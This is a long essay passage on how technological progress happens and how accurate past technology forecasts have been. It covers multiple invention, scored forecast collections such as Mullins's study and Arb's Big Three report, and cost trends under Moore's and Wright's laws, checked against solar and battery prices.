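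David Edgerton, a historian of technology, complains that his colleagues dwell on invention and neglect use. A timeline of inventions puts steam power in the eighteenth century, although people used far more of it in 1900 than in 1800. Histories of the Second World War give a lot of space to rockets and the atomic bomb, but the German army relied heavily on horses. Edgerton's distinction between invention and use differs from the one between sudden and gradual change, since a technology can spread quickly. But a history that stops at the invention leaves out the years in which engineers made most of the small improvements.

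Popular histories also tend to credit a single person, even when several people made the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes sunspots, which four astronomers discovered in 1611, and the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell beat his rival Elisha Gray to the patent office by only a few hours, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that Robert Merton found 261 cases in 1961 and noted that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered more than once, with descriptions going back to at least the early nineteenth century.

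If several people reach the same advance at about the same time, the earlier work they all drew on probably mattered more than any one person's genius. Such cases are evidence against the story of the lone inventor, but not against sudden breakthroughs, because two people can make the same sudden advance in the same year.

Scholars disagree about how common multiple discovery is. The legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. But Ogburn and Thomas drew their list of multiple discoveries mainly from histories of science, so it consists of discoveries that historians already thought worth recording. They also counted some cases generously. They list Samuel Langley beside the Wrights as a claimant to the flying machine, although his piloted version never flew, and they match Gregor Mendel's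 1865 work on heredity with results three botanists reached in 1900.

The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiple discoveries show only that multiple discovery is possible, so he looked for studies that had also counted ordinary discoveries. Structural biologists deposit almost all their finished protein models in a shared database, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, or about 0.02 per cent of the number of successful applications from roughly the same period.

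Both views could be right, because discoveries that look important in advance attract more competitors. In the protein data, papers on structures that more than one team had found received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy considers what could happen if a discoverer had given up. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody will have made it after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, as might be true of an important idea, this falls to 12 per cent. He thinks the ideas most easily lost are those whose importance nobody recognises beforehand, because few people are looking for them. Lemley says that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or an error in an experiment. People who make such discoveries may deserve more credit than Bell does.

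### What steady improvement may owe to breakthroughs

Breakthroughs may deserve their fame if later steady improvement depends on them. Suppose the doubling in the imaginary technology came after 30 years, when engineers had nearly exhausted the old method. If progress would otherwise have stopped, the breakthrough was responsible for both the doubling and the 30 years of improvement that followed, about 60 per cent of the total on the logarithmic scale. Its share falls to about 43 per cent if the old method would have gone on improving at 2 per cent a year, and to 19 per cent only if the old method would have kept up its 5 per cent.

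Some technologies did improve faster after a breakthrough. Korzekwa reports that telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the first laser, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. That is at least 30 doublings, about twice as many as between 1800 and 1945, so a history of bright light could reasonably spend most of its pages on the laser.

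Progress does not always speed up after a breakthrough. Computer hardware improved remarkably smoothly even though engineers replaced the underlying technology several times. Korzekwa considers such speedups a less reliable pattern than the poor quality of first versions.

Breakthroughs also depend on steady improvement, because a new method often needs materials and instruments that others have gradually improved, and then years of further work before it is useful. In the imaginary technology, removing the breakthrough could eliminate 60 per cent of the progress, while removing the steady improvement would eliminate at least 81 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because some of the progress needed both. People probably do remember breakthroughs out of proportion to the jump itself, but whether they give breakthroughs too much credit depends on what would have happened otherwise,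 which is usually hard to know.

### Collections of failed predictions

The collections of quotations that optimists and pessimists rely on leave out most of the evidence. Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions and 50 later worked. Someone collecting embarrassing dismissals could fill a chapter with those 50 and would have no reason to look for the other 950. The chapter could be exactly the same if 950 of the inventions had worked.

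Collections of failed promises have the same fault. People seldom quote a promise that came true, because they now take the result for granted. They enjoy hearing about the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner because that promise failed. The same group of experts can therefore look too pessimistic in a list of failed denials and too optimistic in a list of failed promises.

Later events also determine which predictions people look up. When an invention works, writers search for someone who said it never would, but they have no similar reason to search for someone who in 1900 correctly dismissed a machine that still doesn't exist. People tend to check a promise with a date when the date passes, but they may never check a vague one. They also tend to drop qualifications when they repeat quotations, as they did with Rutherford's.

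Even a complete archive would make people who said an invention would "never" work look worse than their judgement deserved. Unless physics rules the invention out, their forecast can't be confirmed however many years pass, though a single success can refute it. Apart from those cases, every settled forecast of "never" was therefore wrong, however well judged. A forecast with a date can be shown to be right or wrong once the date has passed, so a researcher needs dated forecasts to measure how often forecasters are wrong, and has to count the correct ones as well as the failures.

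## Old forecasts scored against what happened

In 2014 Muehlhauser wished that someone would fund a systematic survey of old forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned one from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, and the result was *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins started with 17 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen and dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 were published between 1964 and 2000 and include a RAND Corporation survey of experts, two NASA reports and several United Nations reports.

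Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and established what had happened for 435 of them. Of these, 128 were about technology, and the rest covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Mullins then excluded 12 forecasts with timing errors of more than 23 years, which left 423 for analysis.

The team took as many forecasts as it could from each document, whether or not they had come true, so the study avoids the main fault of collections of famous quotations. But the team left more than 40 per cent of the usable forecasts unchecked, for lack of time or evidence. If evidence is harder to find about projects that quietly failed, the unchecked forecasts were probably less accurate than the checked ones.

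Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to happen within it. A forecast failed if the event came too early, too late or not at all.

By this rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts succeeded, or 36 per cent. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18 per cent. Success rates also varied by method. The table gives Mullins's results for five methods: extending a series of measurements (quantitative trends), judging the direction of change without one (qualitative trends), using mathematical models, working through imagined futures in games and scenarios, and asking experts for their judgement.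 It leaves out two other methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Successes | Success rate | Forecasts with an arrival date | Average signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 38 | 49% | 52 | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 15 | 42% | 25 | −0.4 |
| Models | 107 | 41 | 38% | 63 | −1.4 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 40 | 31% | 64 | −0.8 |
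| Expert judgement | 58 | 10 | 17% | 19 | −6.3 |

### Experts and random guesses

To test whether each method did better than a random guess, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest forecast in the data (36 years) plus the largest error she had kept (23 years). For a ten-year forecast, seven years count as correct, such as 1997 to 2003, so a guess would succeed 7 ÷ 59, or 12 per cent, of the time. For a thirty-year forecast, 19 years count as correct, which raises the success rate to 32 per cent. The average success rate for forecasts of one to 36 years is 21 per cent.

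Mullins misread her test when she concluded that every method did better than a guess. The experts had 10 successes in 58 forecasts, or 17 per cent, while someone guessing would average about 12. A statistical test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and researchers reject it only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. Mullins's null hypothesis was that a method does at least as well as guessing. A guesser would do as badly as the experts about 30 per cent of the time, so she could not reject it, which means only that the experts may have been as good as guessers. To show that they were better, she would have had to assume that they were not and find that they had too many successes to fit that assumption. They had fewer than a guesser would average, but the shortfall is too small to show that they were worse.

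The 21 per cent figure is a rough benchmark. It averages over spans from one year upwards, but the study had no forecasts shorter than ten years, and 252 of the 423 were for more than 20 years ahead. Over those longer spans, a guess would succeed between 23 and 38 per cent of the time, and the forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time. The ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a guess. Mullins found that no span was more accurate than another, but her rule counts nearly three times as many years as correct for a thirty-year forecast as for a ten-year one, so the longer forecasts were much less precise.

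On the other hand, her imaginary guesser is tested only on events that happen. Many of the forecast events had not happened, and a real guesser would have failed on those too. The benchmark is therefore too low for long forecasts and too high for doubtful events, so the study doesn't show by how much forecasters beat chance.

The gap in success rates between quantitative trend forecasts and expert forecasts is much too large to be luck, but the two groups differ in more than method. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey of 1964. The quantitative forecasts came mainly from three documents. In a NASA report on space technology, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, compared with 17 of 40 in a UN report on urban and rural population and 2 of 10 in a UN report on agriculture. Extending a trend probably helps when the quantity changes smoothly. But the gap in success rates between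 the best and worst of these three documents is larger than the gap between the averages for trends and experts, so the subject and the particular document may matter at least as much as the method.

### Which way the dates were wrong

Mullins's most important finding for the dispute between optimists and pessimists is that forecasters were equally likely to name a date that was too early or too late. Weighting her averages by the number of forecasts gives a signed error of about −1 year and a typical error of about six years in either direction. If this held for technology in general, neither side could claim that history shows a bias in its favour.

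But a timing error needs an arrival date, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts have one. Most strikingly, the expert forecasts were on average six years too pessimistic, which an optimist might like to quote, but only 19 of the 58 have a date. For the other 39, either the event had not happened or the researchers had not looked for its date. (They did not look when a forecast that something would stay the same turned out to be wrong.)

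Scores of past forecasts leave out technologies that have not arrived yet, because their timing errors can't be known. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose ten forecasters each predict that a different technology will arrive in year 20. Five of the technologies arrive, in years 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25. Their errors are −5, −2, 0, +2 and +5 years, which average zero, so the forecasters seem unbiased.

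Suppose the other five have still not arrived by year 50. Each of those forecasts is already at least 30 years too optimistic. Together they add at least 150 years of error, so the average for all ten is at least +15 years. If none of the five has arrived by year 60, the average will be at least +20 years. If one of the technologies never arrives, the average has no final value.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the share of technologies that had arrived by a given year. In the example, three of the ten had arrived by year 20 and five by year 25, and those figures will stay correct whatever happens to the rest. If each forecaster had meant a 50% chance of arrival by year 20, about five should have arrived by then.

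Censoring could easily reverse the result for Mullins's experts. Suppose just ten of the 39 undated forecasts were for technologies that the RAND experts expected by 2000 but that still did not exist in 2018, when she reported. Each would have an error of at least +18 years, and adding them to the 19 dated forecasts would change the average error from −6 years to about +2. The dates also allowed her to find larger pessimistic errors than optimistic ones. By 2018, a forecast made in 1964 for 2000 could have proved as much as 36 years too pessimistic, but could not yet be recorded as more than 18 years too optimistic.

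Some forecasts look too pessimistic because the technology seems to have existed already when they were made. Experts in the RAND survey predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. They also expected general immunisation against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000, though doctors had used vaccines against particular diseases since the early 1900s. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant. These cases are weak evidence about whether people tend to predict technologies too late.

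The same problem affects the 12 outliers that Mullins excluded. Nine of the events happened earlier than forecast and three later, but by the study's own dates, five of the nine had happened before the forecast appeared. Including all 12 would change the overall average from about −1.0 to −1.8 years. Excluding them made the forecasters look less pessimistic, but some of the pessimism it removed probably came from counting events that had already happened.

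Some of the arrival dates are also much less exact than they look. In 1975 NASA predicted that between then and 2000 American spacecraft would return more data to earth than they had in 1974. When a forecast gave a range, Mullins measured from its midpoint, here mid-1987. Her team dated the event to 1988, using a source that described the amount of data as growing exponentially, which gives an error of only half a year. But the forecast was almost certain to come true, and it may have done so many years earlier.

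In the same report, NASA predicted heavy rockets that could land vertically, fly again and make launches cheap, also between 1975 and 2000. A reusable heavy rocket existed by 2018, but Mullins's team recorded no arrival because they decided it had not yet shown the low cost NASA had predicted. If they had considered only the landing, they could have recorded an arrival in 2018 with an error of about +30 years, but the study would then have excluded the forecast as an outlier. In either case, the forecast would not have counted towards the average.

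The study also included no forecasts that something would *not* happen before a certain date. Pessimists often put their forecasts that way, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901, and the study can't show how often they are right. Its finding of equal errors covers only events that did happen, in documents whose writers were predicting that things would happen, so it is not good evidence that technology forecasters have no bias.

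### Other scored collections

Mullins also worked on an earlier study that covered only technology, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It too found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, though again that comparison can include only events with a known date. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

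Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when, because expert methods had produced the most forecasts that eventually came true. The 2018 data conflict with this. About a third of the expert forecasts had an arrival date, compared with two-thirds of those based on quantitative trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts in 2018 came from one survey, so this may only mean that the survey was unusually poor or ambitious. Still, the two studies don't provide enough evidence for Fye and colleagues' conclusion.

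In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent were rated accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The experts gave some of their best ratings to the use of computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

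Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright's summary, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), divides the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those about computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50 per cent. Checking only the forecasts about computers would therefore give a much better impression of futurists than checking only those about medicine or transport.

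Kahn and Wiener's list can also show only errors of optimism, because they predicted that the innovations would arrive before 2000 and an early arrival counted as a success. But three of the outliers that Mullins excluded, on population and the labour force, came from the same book and were too pessimistic by more than 30 years.

They were also very confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He points to a second list in the book, of "less likely" innovations, which they put at even odds "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, five to one, is a probability of 83 per cent, so the innovations on the main list must have been above that. He admits that they may have meant only that most of the 100 had a good chance, perhaps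 65 to 90 per cent each. With 45 per cent correct, they would still have been overconfident, though less so. It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a poor score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

Military forecasts have the best record of those collected so far. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged their accuracy "quite high". *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a later summary for the NATO Defense College, put it at 76 per cent or better, depending on what counts as accurate. This is about twice the rate Mullins found for technology, although the two projects used different forecasts and scoring rules.

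Military technology may be easier to forecast because it takes so long to develop. Kott explains in War on the Rocks that a major American weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten years or more of basic science. A well-informed writer in 1995 could therefore have known about many projects that would produce the equipment of 2020. That would make the forecasts useful for planning military research, but their accuracy would be little evidence of whether anyone can foresee a technology that depends on an undiscovered method. Kott and Perconti also found large differences in accuracy between information technologies and other kinds, so their average accuracy figure may not apply to any one field.

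### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score predictions by people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, and asked the research firm Arb to score predictions from their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss).

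Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. His percentages exclude ambiguous predictions, but the last column of this table counts them as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
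| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid and Heinlein poor, and called the overall record "fine". Leech (2022) similarly concluded in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

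Forecasters can get a high share of predictions right by making easy ones, so Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. But the raters knew what had happened, so hindsight may have led them to rate some of the best predictions as easy.

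Most of the predictions also had no date. For these, Arb assumed that the writer was looking as far ahead as in his dated predictions, on average. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and had a date of their own. Of these, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. The writers were therefore sometimes right about difficult questions, but 25 predictions are far too few to tell whether they usually expected things too early or too late.

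Karnofsky found the three writers by searching for the "Big Three", not by looking for good predictions. One reader of his post replied that a selection effect might remain, because readers may lose interest in science fiction whose imagined future soon looks ridiculous. Another guessed that think tanks and consultancies would do somewhat worse than the novelists because they try to look respectable. The official reports and think-tank studies in Mullins's sample had a success rate of 36 per cent. This doesn't settle which group was better, because Mullins required the date to be roughly right, while Arb usually had no date to check.

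### Why graders disagree

The disagreement is greatest over Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects computing and most other technologies to improve at an accelerating rate. His supporters have put his accuracy at 86 per cent. A critic of Karnofsky's article graded the same list of predictions those supporters had cited and judged only 4 of 59 correct, or 7 per cent.

Karnofsky judges Kurzweil's forecasting record to be somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", based on two projects in which volunteers rated predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For the predictions about 2009, "true" and "weakly true" ratings were about as common as "false" and "weakly false" ones. The predictions about 2019 did much worse. For these, 52 per cent of the ratings were "false", and "false" and "weakly false" ratings together outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one.

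Near misses account for some of the difference. Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate between languages in the early 2000s. Software could later do this well enough to help a tourist, and a generous grader might give him some credit. The critic gave none, because by the date Kurzweil named, the phones did not work as he had described. In Arb's data, counting near misses and ambiguous cases as failures lowers the combined score from 44 to 37 per cent without changing any prediction's rating.

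The graders also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. The critic would not score statements that something "may well" happen, because they remain true even if it doesn't. He or she complained that Arb had marked some of them as right. Mullins's rules also excluded such statements. Excluding them lowers a forecaster's score if graders had counted them as correct.

The score also depends on how several people's ratings are combined. Of all the individual ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12 per cent were "true" and 52 per cent "false". The critic preferred to average the ratings for each prediction first. Only 3 of the 105 predictions then came close enough to "true" to count, and only 32, or 30 per cent, were plainly "false". Averaging reduces both shares because it moves predictions towards the middle whenever raters disagree, so quoting only the fall from 12 to 3 per cent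 exaggerates the case against Kurzweil.

People sometimes disagreed about what a forecast meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb marked this as right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. After a reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Heinlein had meant central control, Arb's data collector changed the score to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it should be marked wrong. They also disagreed about Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, to be paid for on delivery. The data collector thought he meant cheap tickets for the public, which would make him wrong, while the reader thought he meant that the technology would be ready if someone paid for it, which might make him right. The data collector agreed that most of the entries were very far from being forecasts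 that anyone could score cleanly.

Karnofsky and his critic also asked different questions. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and many people replied that nobody can say anything useful about events so far ahead. It was enough for his purpose that novelists' casual guesses, even the non-obvious ones, came true fairly often. The critic asked whether to rely on a futurist's predictions, and thought bold forecasters deserved no extra credit if only their safe predictions came true. By the critic's account, Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions, such as the wide use of cochlear implants, and his boldest predictions failed. In 2001, for example, he wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

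Karnofsky's evidence shows that long-range predictions have some value, but the critic's rules are better for judging dates. Someone who plans for a technology in 2009 and gets it in 2019 has been badly misled, even if the prediction was "essentially" right. But simply counting failures gives a technology that arrived ten years late the same score as one that never arrived. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled hearing that many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, those predictions were up to ten years late, which would make Kurzweil too optimistic about dates but often right about what was coming.

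Karnofsky also expected modern forecasters to do better than the novelists because they spend more time on the evidence and state probabilities. The critic replied that a probability adds little if it rests on a guess about the most important quantity. Careful methods may well help, but these collections can't show whether they do, because their forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Scored forecasts about AI test this more directly.

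Grading forecasts by hand is slow, and Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In January 2025 Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage reported a small attempt to automate the work in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*. He gave language models one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Over repeated runs, one model found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in it, and a newer one found between 12 and 17. Arb's human readers had found 14. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) asked readers whose predictions to score next.

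In the run that Spicer reported, ten predictions matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb did. The model was generally harsher than Arb, and Spicer had already adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not independent evidence that Arb was right. He did not ask the model to rate difficulty, which he expected to be harder to automate. A program like this could score thousands of old forecasts quickly, but without difficulty ratings it could not distinguish bold successes from safe ones.

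## Cost and performance curves that improve steadily

In Mullins's study, forecasts that extrapolated from past measurements had the highest success rate of the main methods, but they covered subjects ranging from spacecraft to crops. Other researchers have tested extrapolation with better data on the narrower question of how fast a product's cost falls. Their results are the best evidence that technology improves gradually, and also show how fast gradual improvement can be.

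### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began in 1965 with a prediction by Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. In its general form, the law holds that the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage every year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost after t years, p(0) is the cost at the start, and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year.

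In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time:

p = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the number of units manufacturers have made so far, B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly they learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

A government that wants cheap solar power can wait if costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, but if they fall with production, as in Wright's law, someone has to buy the expensive early panels. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means using only earlier data to forecast outcomes that are already known. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

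Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially, as Nagy and colleagues found. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls at a constant rate of about 10.6 per cent a year, as it would under Moore's law. Such data can't show whether production makes a technology cheaper or whether it gets cheaper anyway and people then buy more of it.

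Forecasters who use Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. Factories may or may not learn from those in other countries, or from makers of a slightly different design. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that equally defensible choices about whose production to count can lead to very different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

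### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to be. They start with y, the natural logarithm of the cost, because equal changes in y are equal percentage changes in cost. Each year's value is the previous year's value plus a steady drift and a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

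The drift μ is the same as in Moore's law. The shock n(t) comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation K, so K measures how erratic the technology's cost is. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage raises the price by 20 per cent, the rise is permanent in a random walk, and the next forecast starts from the new price. A forecast from an ordinary trend line would have the price return to the line.

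To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest log cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate every year, and the average over m years is only an estimate of the true drift, so any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. Together they give the formula:

E[(ℰ/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here ℰ is the error in the forecast log cost, K̂ is the estimate of K from the same m changes, and E[…] is the average over many forecasts. In the last bracket, τ comes from the shocks and τ²/m from misjudging the drift. The fraction before the bracket accounts for the uncertainty in K̂ and is close to 1 when m is large. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the bracket equals 10 + 20 = 30, so most of the error comes from misjudging the drift. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket is about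 10 + 3 = 13.

Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors and Japanese beer. They used every run of five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, as far as the records allowed, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula describes, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts.

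The reason seems to be that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They therefore added a number, θ, for the part of one year's shock that carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. They chose that value to fit the errors, so the match is partly built in, but a single value might not have worked for 20 different horizons.

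Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias. Over longer periods, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, so extending the trend was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

### A solar forecast checked in 2026

Farmer and Lafond use solar modules, or panels, as an example. In 2013 modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. From past prices, they estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, with m = 33. The central forecast for 2026, 13 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.3), or about $0.22 per watt in 2013 dollars.

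With θ included, the variance of the log price is:

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

For 2026 the variance of the log price is 0.15² × 33.1, or about 0.74, so the standard deviation is 0.86. One standard deviation multiplies or divides the price by e^0.86, or about 2.4, so the price should be between $0.09 and $0.53 about two-thirds of the time. Two standard deviations give a 95 per cent band from $0.04 to $1.25. The same calculation for 2030 gives a chance of about 5 per cent that modules will cost more than in 2013, as Farmer and Lafond reported.

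Actual module prices in 2026 varied by market. Chinese exporters charged $0.106 per watt in November, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026) put the cheapest type in Europe at $0.128 per watt. pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026) reported a median American price of $0.28 early in the year. The table converts these prices to 2013 dollars, assuming US inflation of about 40 per cent since 2013, and gives the year in which the central forecast would have reached each one.

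| Market | Price per watt in 2026 | In 2013 dollars | Forecast year for that price | Signed timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports | $0.106 | $0.076 | 2037 | −11 |
| Europe | $0.128 | $0.091 | 2035 | −9 |
| United States | $0.28 | $0.20 | 2027 | −1 |

The central forecast was too pessimistic in all three markets. The Chinese price is about a third of the forecast, and under the model a price that low had roughly a 10 per cent chance. That price is still well inside the 95 per cent band, but the band is so wide that it also includes prices higher than in 2013. A single outcome is therefore a weak test of the model, and the thousands of earlier forecasts are better evidence.

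Prices also reflect more than technology. Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) reported in October that ample supply was keeping Chinese panel prices close to most manufacturers' cash costs, so prices may not stay that low. In the United States, trade rules helped raise the median panel price from $0.25 to $0.28 in about a year, although the panels had not got worse.

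Still, the long-run fall is far too large to result from a temporary glut. Farmer and Lafond calculate that the price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years. No single breakthrough accounts for this. TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, an article on figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, attributes 55 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar electricity since 2010 to modules and inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid. Cheaper installation and lower overheads were among the other causes.

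However, the cost of solar electricity has recently stopped falling. The agency found that it was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024 (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026).

A trend in price is also easier to extend than a trend in use. Farmer and Lafond mentioned that simple extrapolation would have solar power supplying 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only a minority of energy use. Their forecast of solar module prices was too pessimistic, while the extrapolation of solar use was much too optimistic.

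### Experts and trends

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts that experts had made in structured surveys with forecasts from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The models used only data available at the time. Both sets of forecasts gave ranges of likely costs for 2019, at most ten years ahead. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen, as listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

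The models' ranges, which should have contained the actual cost 90 per cent of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both the models and the experts were too pessimistic about progress, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

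The models were too pessimistic because costs fell faster than they had before. Meng and colleagues think widespread policies and market forces probably changed the whole energy sector. If so, the results for the six technologies share a cause, and they are closer to one test of the models than to six independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* also reports the researchers' warning that six technologies are too few to show that models usually beat experts.

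Expert opinion on the future cost of wind power has changed quickly. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that most experts did not anticipate the recent fall in costs, when each doubling of onshore wind capacity cut costs by two to four times the usual percentage. By 2020 experts expected future costs to be about 50 per cent lower than they had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

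Ajay Gambhir, who has studied cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80 per cent in ten years, even though solar power's costs have done so. This may explain some of the pessimism, but experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Experts who expected costs to stay near their current level would have been too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about nuclear power, whose costs rose. Some forecasters may also have had an interest in making nuclear power look cheap.

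Experts also tend to be overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, write that actual costs and performance too often fall outside the ranges experts give. Farmer and Lafond's wide solar band may reflect the uncertainty better than an expert's narrow range.

### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries are another example of fast but gradual progress. The price of a cell fell from $7,500 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 1991 to $181 in 2018, according to Our World in Data, or about 13 per cent a year. The average price of a complete battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF.

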